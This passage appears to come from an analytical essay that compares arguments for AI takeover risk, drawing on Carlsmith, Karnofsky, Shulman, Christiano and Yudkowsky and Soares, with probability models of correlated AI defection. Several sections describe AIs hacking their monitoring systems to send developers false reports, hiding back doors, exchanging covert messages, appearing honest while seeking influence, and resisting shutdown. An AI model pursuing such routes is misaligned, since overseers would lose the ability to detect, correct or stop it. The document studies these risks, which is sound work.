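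There are precedents for this. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear power stations. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have mostly avoided human cloning on ethical grounds, though almost nobody was making money from it. Climate change, his counterexample, is a closer match for a technology that companies and governments badly want. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were paying attention by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem when Carlsmith wrote.

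He also gives reasons why warning shots in particular might not save us:

- People may respond by hiding the symptom. If developers punish an AI for lying, it may learn only to avoid the lies that they can detect.
- Smarter systems can tell when they would get caught, so the number of incidents may fall even if the underlying problem is no better. Developers could then conclude that earlier systems had misbehaved out of stupidity.
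- Less cautious companies or governments may carry on regardless, which puts pressure on the careful ones. If the safest methods also make AI slower or less useful, anyone who uses them pays a price.

### Do the systems of 2026 qualify?

Carlsmith put the probability that premise one would be true by 2070 at 65 per cent. By October 2026, there was a reasonable case that AI had already met part of it.

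The clearest evidence is on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both groups are skilled persuaders, so the comparison is close to the one Carlsmith asks for. But persuading a stranger to donate to charity is very different from persuading a general to change sides, which is the skill that would confer significant power.

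OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its safety rules. This is the company's own threshold, and crossing it doesn't show that Astra beats the best human hackers. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. That version completed an attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older OpenAI model.

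Research is the weakest case, at least if the standard is near-complete automation. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The study covered only those two cases, and newer models have since overtaken the one it used.

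The planning and awareness conditions look less contentious. In February 2025, Carlsmith wrote that existing AI agents already met many of the planning and motivation conditions he thinks are necessary for dangerous power-seeking.

Whether premise one is already true depends mostly on how strictly we read "automate". It is probably true if beating experts at a few kinds of persuasion or hacking is enough, but not yet true if an AI has to do the whole job of a political strategist or a research scientist. Someone who now regards premise one as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, gets a probability of about 8 per cent for the argument's conclusion, or about 10 per cent if they regard premise two as certain as well.

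That arithmetic probably overstates the danger from current systems. The first systems to meet a low capability threshold are likely to be the weak ones Carlsmith warned about, so a 40 per cent chance that they would win seems too high. Later systems, built by 2070, could be far more capable.

### When takeover isn't easy

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith argues that the usual case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, by many different routes. He says his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the details of an AI's choice about whether to seek power if takeover were harder.

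His framework compares an AI's best plan for taking over with its best harmless alternative. He doesn't write it as a formula, but his description comes to roughly this. The AI will attempt a takeover if

*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, and *A*, which Carlsmith calls ambition, is how much the AI values having taken over. *I*, or inhibition, is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. *F* is how much it dislikes a failed attempt, and *N* is how much it values the harmless alternative.

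In a revised version of the framework, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal ten million dollars. She would have to lie, and then live abroad under a false name, and she thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Suppose the money is worth 12 to her under those conditions, minus 2 for her dislike of lying and stealing, while failure is worth −20 and keeping her job is worth 1. With an even chance, the theft is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so she stays honest. With a 95 per cent chance, it is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so she steals the money. The theft becomes the better choice above 70 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example works like Carlsmith's billion-dollar cheque, since only her chances change.

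If an AI is almost certain to win, *F* hardly matters. If it also has many routes to victory, it can probably find one it doesn't much mind, so *I* hardly matters either. A slight preference for ruling the world is then enough to motivate an attempt. This is why Bostrom can imagine an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. Carlsmith points out that if the attempt had even a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, the plan would look much less appealing.

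An AI with roughly human abilities would seldom have such good odds by itself, so premise five affects premise four. If the AIs probably can't win, fewer will try on a large scale. Carlsmith's 2021 premises go from trying to winning, so a reader who estimates them one by one can easily miss this effect.

Many AIs acting together might have better odds, and Carlsmith discusses them more in the revised version. He thinks the argument from easy takeover still works if a group of AIs could easily coordinate to take over, or if each could easily act on its own and the combined result was that humans lost power. He also says it isn't clear how much advantage a true superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. Those AIs might keep a superintelligence in check, but they might also be the threat themselves, which is roughly Karnofsky's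 worry.

Carlsmith calls a situation a "global vulnerability condition" if humans keep power only because AIs choose not to take it, or because we succeed in restricting what they can do. He is fairly hopeful about avoiding a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, but only because he expects other powerful AIs to be available to help. He thinks the global vulnerability condition will be much harder to avoid, because relying on those other AIs leaves us vulnerable to them.

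### Other ways to divide the argument

Carlsmith cut the 2021 report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection from Oxford University Press. The shorter version keeps the six premises and the 2070 deadline, judging by Thorstad's restatement of it. In its conclusion, Carlsmith describes AI developers as trying to build something like a second advanced species, potentially much more powerful than we are. This again goes far beyond what premise one requires.

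*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto a different set of claims. It separates the claim that some capable AIs will develop misaligned goals from the claim that some of those AIs will seek power to achieve them, which Carlsmith's third and fourth premises combine. Separating them makes it easier to match each claim to experiments. The review also requires "situational awareness", meaning that an AI knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Carlsmith's strategic awareness is about understanding power in the world, and an AI could have a lot of one and little of the other.

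80,000 Hours breaks the argument down differently in its profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025). It claims that people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals, that such AI may be inclined to seek power, that it could disempower humanity, and that people might create it without enough safeguards. The profile has no separate intermediate step like Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage. Because the profile is meant to help readers choose careers, 80,000 Hours also claims that the problem is neglected and that progress is possible.

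Leonard Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100 differs from Carlsmith's most in how it treats capability. His first premise is that it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. He then argues that people will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that the misaligned AI will try to disempower us. He concludes that if it is able to and tries, it will succeed. Dung doesn't need Carlsmith's fifth premise, about whether power-seeking will grow into disempowerment, because his first premise already covers this. A sceptic who accepts that AI will beat the best humans at hacking or persuasion, but thinks that governments would still defeat it, can therefore accept Carlsmith's first four premises but has to reject Dung's first.

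## Why argue from weak assumptions about capability, and what that costs

Dung's first premise is that AI will be able to disempower humanity. Karnofsky assumes much less. In his essay on Cold Takes, he lets sceptics assume that AIs will never be much more capable than skilled people, and argues that AIs could defeat us anyway. His argument therefore doesn't depend on predicting superintelligence, and people who do expect it have even more reason to accept his conclusion.

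Arguing from weak assumptions is useful with readers who find superintelligence far-fetched, because they can no longer dismiss the risk by saying that superintelligence will never exist. But a conclusion that stays the same while its premises change can look suspicious. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that several writers, including Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, have suggested that the arguments for AI risk have "drifted" over time. He sees some drift himself, but replies that the basic argument has stayed the same, at least for him and many people he knows: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and might have reasons to disempower us. He doesn't think the argument ever depended on a sudden jump in ability or a single dominant AI. Sotala's 2012 warning about digital minds that develop over decades partly supports him.

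### If weaker AIs could win, stronger ones could too

Suppose human-level AIs would have a 30 per cent chance of defeating humanity if they tried. If extra capability never lowers that chance, more capable AIs would have at least a 30 per cent chance. Karnofsky's argument therefore gives a lower bound on the danger from more capable AIs.

The inference works in only one direction. Even if human-level AIs would certainly lose, a superintelligence might win, so a critic who refutes Karnofsky still has to answer Bostrom.

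The floor also depends on everything else staying the same, including how many AIs there are, where they start and how well people can defend themselves. A cleverer model may cost more to run, so its owner might run fewer copies. Karnofsky mentions this in a footnote and expects the copies together to be at least as productive as several hundred million human-like ones. That seems reasonable if productivity is what matters, but if the AIs win by being in a great many offices and control rooms at once, fewer, cleverer copies might do worse.

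An AI's starting position could also depend on how capable it is. People may give a human-level AI access to payrolls and power stations because it seems no more dangerous than an employee, but they might keep a superintelligence in a guarded laboratory. The superintelligence would then start with less access, though the laboratory might not contain it.

The world's defences may also improve as AI does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest two ways this could happen in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Governments could make laboratories check that they aren't synthesising dangerous DNA, and a huge effort on Internet security could make it harder for AIs to hide code. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for such changes but don't count on them. If the changes happened, a clever AI in 2045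 might have worse odds than a less clever one in 2030. So the inference that a stronger AI could win if a weaker one could is much safer when both exist at the same time than when they are decades apart.

Finally, the lower bound on the AIs' chance of winning assumes that they try to win, and better training methods might produce strong AIs with no interest in trying.

### What each author drops

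Other writers have weakened different assumptions. Carl Shulman described several routes to takeover to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a fictional takeover by an AI called Sable, which doesn't begin as a superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) weakens them the most, arguing that people could lose power without any attack.

The table compares these with the arguments from earlier sections. "Exotic technology" means inventions far beyond anything that exists, such as molecular machines that build copies of themselves.

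| Argument | Quality superintelligence | Fast take-off | One dominant AI | Exotic technology | What the argument relies on instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Dropped | Dropped for ability, kept for the number of copies | Dropped | Mostly dropped | Numbers, coordination, human allies, a safe headquarters |
| Carlsmith | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Strong incentives to deploy risky AIs, and people failing to correct them |
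| Kokotajlo | Dropped, though the AIs plan and persuade somewhat better than people | Not needed | Dropped | Dropped | Diplomacy, and human armies to recruit |
| Shulman, in Patel | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Mostly dropped | Coordination, control of the AIs' own servers, human factions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story | Postponed | Postponed | Kept, but only for the story | Postponed | Copies inside many companies, secrecy, human helpers |
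| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Competition that replaces people in economies, states and cultures |

Carlsmith's row appears to have the weakest capability assumption, but that makes his fifth premise, that AI power-seeking would scale to disempowering all of humanity, harder to support. He says that readers should bear his low capability threshold in mind when they assign probabilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't assume that AIs coordinate, so the most common objection to Karnofsky doesn't apply to it. It assumes instead that institutions will neglect people whose participation they no longer need. Someone who thinks voters could keep those institutions under control will reject that assumption, however capable the AIs are.

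### How a weaker premise can make a weaker argument

Weakening one premise makes an argument more probable only if the other premises don't have to change. Karnofsky's human-level AIs are easier to believe in than a superintelligence, but to defeat humanity they would have to be numerous and act together, whereas one superintelligence might be enough.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose AIs turn out to be hostile. A reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence by some date, and a 95 per cent chance that it would win. The argument from superintelligence then comes out at 38 per cent. The same reader thinks human-level AI is twice as likely, at 80 per cent. But she gives only a 50 per cent chance that there would be enough copies, a 50 per cent chance that they would coordinate, and an 80 per cent chance that they would then win:

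0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16

Although its premise about capability is twice as likely, the argument from human-level AI is less than half as probable.

The order reverses for someone who gives superintelligence only a 5 per cent chance but agrees about everything else. They get less than 5 per cent from the first argument and still 16 per cent from the second.

The risks from the two arguments can also be added. The first reader sees a 40 per cent chance that AI reaches human level but stops short of superintelligence. Human-level AIs would win in a fifth of those cases, which adds 8 percentage points to the original 38. So Karnofsky's argument matters even to readers who expect superintelligence, because they could be wrong.

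In this example, assuming only human-level coordination weakens the argument as much as any other limit on capability. An economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. The model begins with AIs that match an average person both at tasks and at coordinating. If the AIs become superhuman at tasks but coordinate no better, production gets cheaper, but the best size for a firm made of AIs doesn't grow. If they coordinate better instead, the best size grows, and beyond a certain point the output of each copy increases without limit.

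The model is about firms making products, but it raises a problem for Karnofsky, whose argument needs hundreds of millions of AI copies to work as one force. If human organisations stop growing because people coordinate imperfectly, AIs that were human-level in *every* respect might stop at a similar size. Karnofsky's argument may therefore assume AIs that are superhuman at coordination and human-level at everything else. A revolt may need less coordination than a firm does, since rebels can act on a shared signal without managing each other's work, but building weapons and running a headquarters are much more like running a firm.

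### Do we need to know how it would happen?

Shulman's test for claims of this kind is that if something is quite likely, it shouldn't be very hard to produce coherent rough outlines of how it could happen. He compares this to drawing random samples from a range of possible futures. If takeover is common in that range, some of the samples should include a takeover.

Patel gives the reply he thinks Yudkowsky would make. A very strong chess program will almost certainly beat you, but you can't predict its moves. If you could, you would play as well as it does.

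Shulman answers that we can still say a lot about how strong chess players win. They build up a better position and later turn it into captures and checks. Similarly, we may not know which security hole an AI would use, but we know how hacking works, how states bargain and how fast people invent things in particular fields. As a lower bound, he suggests asking how much leverage an AI would have if it were at least as good at politics as effective human politicians.

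His outlines begin with an AI hacking the machines that run the programs developers use to train it, monitor it and check it for lies. If it succeeded, it could send the developers reassuring reports while ignoring their controls. After that, he favours methods that need knowledge more than equipment. The AIs could steal money, as North Korea does, and hire people with it. They could threaten to start a pandemic, so that governments would hesitate to destroy their servers. He avoids methods that need a lot of new technology or might not work, because he thinks public discussion lacks the more ordinary ones.

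Shulman also concedes that stealing tens of billions of dollars wouldn't pay for a national army and that propaganda isn't "a magic weapon". He mentions that the Soviet Union had about 50,000 people working on biological weapons and didn't achieve very much, which he attributes to the technology of the time. That is a discouraging precedent for an argument from numbers, since those people also had a superpower paying for their laboratories. Human-level AIs would have modern biology and their numbers, but not the enormous expansion of thinking that Shulman's AIs could apply to it.

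The same difficulty affects his lower bound. An effective politician is a modest comparison for the AIs he was discussing, which become much better than the best people, but it is close to the top of the range for a human-level AI. Karnofsky's examples of what a copy might be good at don't include winning over generals.

Patel supports Shulman with the case of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades persuading southern segregationists that he was on their side and then, as president, did more for liberal causes than anyone since Franklin Roosevelt. Johnson's career shows that a person can deceive shrewd people for decades, but he rose through offices that already existed. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that there is no "Dictator of Earth" position to fill, and that large empires mostly took centuries to build. Another commenter adds that luck matters too, and that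 if we could rerun Vladimir Putin's career a hundred times from the age of thirty, he might end up ruling Russia only once.

If nobody could sketch a plausible takeover after years of trying, Shulman's test would give good evidence against one, but a plausible sketch is much weaker evidence that a takeover will happen. It is easy to outline a bank robbery, yet most banks go for years without one. Shulman seems to agree, since he describes all these routes and still puts the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five. One reason for his estimate is that AIs plotting a revolt would have to keep producing work that pleased the people training them. He thinks this would make their position much harder than that of any human conspirators in history.

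Without superintelligence, advocates also lose the chess reply, that the AIs would think of something beyond us. Skilled people could think of any plan that human-level AIs could, and could write it down. Advocates of the modest argument therefore need to give more detail than Bostrom has to. Karnofsky's appendix on how AIs could avoid being shut down provides some of that detail, but it doesn't cover the war itself.

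### How the Sable story begins

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's detailed takeover story, starts above human level, though below the point where nobody could compete with it. The story can look at first like a takeover by human-level AI. But on the book's website, in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they say that it starts with AIs that are "weakly smarter-than-human but not superintelligent", where smarter than human means at least better than the most competent people across a wide range of difficult tasks.

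The AI's advantages are larger than "weakly" suggests. AI in Context collects passages from the book about them in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its own retelling. Sable remembers what it learns, and thinks better the more machines it runs on. Its developer, Galvanic, tests it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, during which it does more than a trillion steps of thinking. That would take a person at least fourteen thousand years if each step were worth one English word. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, but decides not to because that would attract attention. No skilled remote worker could match this. In Bostrom's terms, Sable is already close to a speed or collective superintelligence.

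According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable can't redesign itself at first, because further training would change its goals and it isn't clever enough to rebuild itself by hand. So it spends three years on ordinary crime and influence. It steals a copy of its own model and gains access to 2,000 chips, a hundredth of the number in the overnight test. It earns money as a freelancer, runs scams, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival AI companies. It then causes a pandemic that gives people cancer, and people need its help to find cures. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and companies replace the dead with robots that Sable controls. It becomes superintelligent only after that, and then takes about a week to invent molecular machines.

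By that point the humans have almost lost. The story is thus the kind of outline Shulman asks for, in which most of the damage happens without quality superintelligence or exotic technology. It also relies on luck, since the virus gets out partly because a security guard is distracted and a researcher blames his symptoms on stress.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the Sable story. Those arguments are about superintelligence. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version, and could have let Sable become superintelligent almost immediately. They think ten or a hundred stories with the same ending might be more convincing than one, and they invite doubters to write a detailed story that ends well. They find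 that hopeful stories tend to make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

This challenge is fair if the AI is superintelligent. With human-level AI, a story in which the police arrest the helpers and someone switches off the servers isn't obviously unrealistic.

*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* says that the story used one dominant AI because many would be harder to write, and that a group carrying out the same plan would do just as well. AI in Context's film comes closer to Karnofsky's population of AIs by making Sable a larger version of current language models that thinks in words and runs as many separate copies. This brings back the question of whether the copies would stay on the same side, which the book avoids by giving Sable a single shared mind.

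### Is there such a thing as human-level AI?

Another objection to the modest argument is that AI's abilities may always be uneven, so that no system ever matches a person in every ability. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* says that even the top 1 per cent of people differ enormously in ability. The commenter also suspects that any AI able to learn as generally as a person will be superhuman anyway, because it can use more hardware and take in information much faster than we can through our eyes and ears.

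*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of one version of this objection. Its conceited chess player, Mr. Humman, insists that no single number can sum up a player's strength, because players are good at different tactics. Players do differ in this way, but chess ratings still predict who wins fairly well. However, chess has fixed rules and one opponent, while a takeover might require hacking, engineering, persuasion and war, so a single measure of ability may be less useful for predicting who would win.

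An uneven AI could be more or less dangerous than a person with the same average ability, depending on the plan. If any one of several routes would be enough, the AIs can choose the one that uses their best skill, but if a plan needs every skill in turn, their worst skill decides the result. Copying doesn't help, because a million copies of an AI that can't tell when an ally is lying will all be fooled. Karnofsky's long chain of recruiting people, acquiring property and building weapons looks like this second kind of plan. Carlsmith's capability condition avoids the problem, but it also includes systems that have only one powerful skill.

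Others accept that AI could match people but expect it to overtake them almost at once. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggests that doubling the money spent on computing might turn an AI that is below human level into one far above it. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model three or four times larger might be enough for a similar jump. They compare this to the step from chimpanzee brains to human ones, but admit that the jump might instead need a new design and many more years.

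A short human-level period would weaken Karnofsky's version of the argument, because his AIs need time to multiply, earn money and find somewhere safe to run. The danger would remain, since the next AIs would be stronger. A short period might even encourage an early attack because, as Shulman points out, some AIs would rather act soon than wait for a newer generation to replace them. Such an attack would probably fail, but it could do a lot of harm first.

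People might also choose to prolong the period of human-level AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general ability at roughly the human level, and accepts that such systems would still carry many risks. If Karnofsky is right, governments would have to limit not only how capable each AI may be, but also how many copies anyone could run or what those copies could control.

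## AI systems that already run the economy and the military turning together

What AIs control may matter more than their number. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs need a safe headquarters, human helpers and an arsenal before they can win. They could skip most of this if people had already put AI in charge of factories, power grids, police forces and armies. Enough of the deployed systems would only have to turn against their operators at about the same time for a shared reason, which is called correlated defection.

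This version of the argument depends less on the AIs' abilities than the others do, because an AI that can run a power station can also stop running it. But it assumes that people will hand over so much to AI systems that they couldn't recover if the systems failed, and that the systems will fail together.

### Christiano's scenario

The best-known account is *What failure looks like* (2019), a two-part post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the first part, people slowly lose influence as AI pursues whatever is easy to measure, which is close to gradual disempowerment. The second part ends in a sudden collapse.

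That collapse begins with "influence-seeking" systems, which try to keep and expand their influence. Christiano compares them to corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies, which tend to gain power unless competitors or deliberate efforts hold them back.

Training might produce such systems by accident. It tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wants influence and understands its situation will score well too, because an AI gets more responsibility by doing a good job. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen, but he worries because influence is useful for many different goals, and few of them are what developers intend. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might become roughly loyal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seekers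 would appear by default.

They would also be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. An overseer has to out-think the system it is checking, so once AIs are more sophisticated than people, the overseers must be AIs too, and they might also only seem honest. The argument that overseers must be AIs is weaker for human-level AI, because people could still understand what such a system was doing if they had time to look, although they might not have time to look at millions of copies.

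The scenario starts with AI systems providing useful services, giving sensible policy advice and making money for their owners. Occasionally one goes badly wrong. Christiano imagines an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that seizes resources to avoid being shut down. People would understand the danger in general terms but struggle to say how large it was, and fixing it might be expensive. He adds that a society that is good at catching small failures may never have a medium-sized one that frightens it into doing more.

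In this scenario, people come to depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. An influence-seeking system may then gain more by turning on its operators than by serving them, because it is more likely to succeed than before, even though its goals haven't changed. Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar cheque makes the same point.

Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few AI systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. This exposes other systems to conditions unlike those in their training, and some of them fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. The whole episode might look like an ordinary war or a collapse of infrastructure, but afterwards powerful influence-seeking systems remain, and people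 probably can't get rid of them.

Some systems in this cascade defect because they see an opportunity, but others can break without having bad goals or coordinating with the rest. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Engineers repaired most of the machines within days. The repairs would have been much harder if some of the computers had been working to prevent them.

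Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster. As armies, police forces and government offices become more automated, leaders depend on a complicated system. One day military leaders give an order and find it ignored. They may panic and try to respond, but the response runs into the same problem.

Leaders might not notice how dependent on AI they had become. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world with many deployed AIs, which would work quickly and know their fields from far more data than any person has seen. Today, someone who puts an AI to work often has to understand the job quite well, but AIs could take over deploying AIs too.

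Readers disagreed about whether this story involves robot armies. One commenter on *What failure looks like* complained that its wording had led Dylan Matthews of Vox to describe people becoming irrelevant without a military takeover. Christiano agreed that the word "influence" had probably given the wrong impression, and said it includes control of the military. But he thought failure would come before a robot army could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

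### An army that ignores its orders

Shulman gave Patel a more military version. As in his other outlines, the AIs have already hacked the computers that people use to supervise them. People keep building robots and factories with the AIs' help. By the time the AIs act, the military is largely automated, and the takeover can consist of the military disobeying an order from its government.

Patel wondered why anyone would build such an army. Shulman answered that states distrust each other. If AI greatly speeds up industry, a major power that stays out of the expansion will be helpless against a rival that joins in. A country that is a year or two ahead can wait, because it can build its robots later. Once rivals catch up, each may decide that the risk of a robot revolt is smaller than the risk of being defenceless. Shulman added that refusing to build a formal army might not help, since AIs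 would also operate the robots in the factories.

Patel then objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI control of every robot. Shulman replied that the AIs would have designed the robots' software to be vulnerable from the start. Patel supported this with the story of Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, who he said gave himself secret access to all Unix machines. Thompson's 1984 lecture showed only how a programmer could hide a back door that nobody would find by reading the program's source code. This is still a fair reason to think that human-level AIs could do the same, since a human did it in the 1980s, but hiding back doors in every weapon of a suspicious army would be much harder.

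In Shulman's case, the AIs subvert the software before people hand over the weapons. Christiano's case doesn't need this step, because his AIs can behave perfectly until they turn against people.

Patel also pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong beat the United States with old weapons, so humans might hold out against a robot army. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but failed to suppress small groups because of ethical, legal and reputational limits, and because they couldn't watch everyone. AIs with plenty of cheap labour could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. With Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies, each would have to watch about 27 people, which is quite feasible if simpler software does most of the listening. With 160,000 copies, each would have to watch about 50,000.

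### How much correlation matters

Suppose that 1,000 AI systems run a country's essential services, and that a takeover succeeds if at least 600 of them defect together. Each has a 0.3 probability of defecting in the right circumstances. With these invented numbers, the chance of a takeover depends heavily on whether the systems choose independently.

If 1,000 AI systems each decide independently, with a 30% chance of defecting, the expected number of defectors is 300, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5. Reaching 600 defectors would be more than 20 standard deviations above the average, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁸⁰.

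If all 1,000 systems are copies of one model and share one disposition, they all defect or none do. The chance of a takeover is then 30 per cent, even though each system is no more likely to defect than before.

Between these extremes, suppose there are ten independent families of 100 systems each, perhaps built by ten different companies. A takeover then needs at least six of the ten families:

P(6 or more of 10) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(10−*k*), for *k* = 6 to 10 ≈ 0.047

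That is about 5 per cent, much lower than with one family but far higher than with 1,000 independent systems. It rises to 16 per cent with five families of 200, and to about 22 per cent with three equal families, of which two would be enough. Having several suppliers helps only a little if three companies supply nearly all of a country's AI.

Systems with independent dispositions can also turn together because of a shared event. Suppose there is a one in three chance of a war, and each system defects with probability 0.7 in a war and 0.1 otherwise, so the average probability is still 0.3. If war comes, about 700 systems defect, and the number is almost certain to reach 600. If it doesn't, about 100 defect. The chance of a takeover is therefore 33 per cent, slightly higher than with a single shared disposition.

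The table shows what happens if a takeover needs fewer defectors.

| Arrangement of the 1,000 systems | 200 needed | 400 needed | 600 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | almost certain | almost impossible | almost impossible |
| Ten independent families | 85% | 35% | 5% |
| One shared disposition | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Independent, with a one in three chance of war | 33% | 33% | 33% |

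Using a variety of AI systems protects people only if a takeover needs a larger share of the systems than would normally defect. If 200 systems would be enough for a takeover, ten different families are nearly three times as dangerous as one, because at least two of the ten are quite likely to be bad. People who favour a diverse AI industry as a safeguard therefore assume that a minority of hostile AIs could not win.

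Karnofsky's comparison with a revolution, in his essay on Cold Takes, suggests that a rebelling minority could grow, because one group's rebellion can persuade others that they would succeed too. If any of the ten families would join once four others had turned, a takeover that needs six would happen whenever four defected of their own accord, and its chance would rise from 5 per cent to 35 per cent. The example leaves out the loyal systems' response, which could lower the chance.

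### Would the AIs be alike?

Cost is the main reason to expect AIs to resemble each other. Because training a leading model costs much more than running one, most organisations will rent a copy and adapt it. A bank's adviser, a hospital's scheduler and a shipping company's planner could all run on the same model. Some organisations, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier, will train their own. But a failed training run is very expensive, so they have good reason to copy methods that have already worked. Companies that use one generation of AI to build the next may also pass on its flaws.

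If this is right, misaligned and aligned systems will rarely exist side by side. The first advanced model's character will matter a great deal, because most of the others will resemble it. That similarity is good if the first model is safe, but if it is deceptive, people may get little warning. A deceptive AI that expects a different kind of system to replace it has a reason to act early, even with poor odds, and people might catch it. If it expects its replacement to share its aims, it can wait for a better chance.

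However, similar training methods needn't produce similar goals. Companies adapt models with further training on their own data, and a model trained to handle insurance claims might end up with different inclinations from one trained to fly drones. Those who expect uniformity reply that this extra training mostly teaches a general system a particular task without changing its deeper aims. Whether they are right may depend on how much the extra training changes the model, and on whether future systems have coherent aims at all.

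Even if every company uses the same flawed method, the resulting systems might go wrong in different ways. One might value its own survival, and another some odd stand-in for customer satisfaction. Both would be misaligned, but neither would have much reason to help the other.

AIs could also come to turn together by communicating. Shulman told Patel that encrypted messages are intrinsically difficult to stop, and that AIs could leave references in web pages, scientific papers or company networks that only another AI would understand. Patel thought this was one of the more straightforward parts of the scenario. It is reasonable to think a message could get through, but harder to accept that its recipient would act on it, and an AI that proposes a revolt to a loyal AI reveals its own intentions.

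Copies of one model may not need to send messages to coordinate, because each can expect the others to do what it would do in the same situation. A war that everyone knows about could then serve as the signal to act. This works less well if the copies have seen different information, since they may reach different conclusions about when to act.

### Would other AIs stop them?

The most persuasive objection to Christiano's scenario comes from a commenter on his post, who argues that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have a reason to police each other and make society more robust. The commenter compares them to world leaders. If every leader launched a coup at once, the world might not recover, but nobody worries much about this because leaders have no good way to coordinate or to commit to a deal that would hold afterwards.

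A reply pointed to China's warlord era in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders seized power at around the same time without strong coordination. It suggested that today's leaders don't do this because most of them, especially in rich democracies, couldn't serve their values better after a coup than they can with the power they already have. Influence-seeking AIs might have more reason to seize power, because they might expect people to take back control eventually or see a chance to seize resources that humans own.

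The warlords are a mixed precedent. They show that a breakdown doesn't require a plan, and the fighting among them did not protect civilians. But they already had troops who were used to obeying them personally. An AI that manages a port has no such followers unless the other machines at the port will obey it. The objector said the question was whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

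If only some AI systems defected, humans might keep control of some countries and lose others. Another commenter on *What failure looks like* imagined AI seizing control of the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed loyal. By Karnofsky's definition humanity would not have lost, even though people in the United States and China would no longer control their countries.

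Loyal AIs could also report the disloyal ones. Shulman thinks this is a serious problem for conspirators, because developers can train AIs on the results of their reports. An AI that produced checkable evidence of a plot would score better than one that hid it, so training would push the whole system towards informing. Patel compared the plotters to a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who could do his job well and still pass on secrets. Shulman answered that nobody was adjusting the spy's brain each time he slightly helped or harmed the project. Being able to retrain the AIs is a large advantage, but people have it only while they control the training. The method also depends on at least one AI informing first, which copies with the same disposition might never do.

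AIs may have other reasons to keep working with people, such as the gains from trade.

### Experiments on AIs cooperating against instructions

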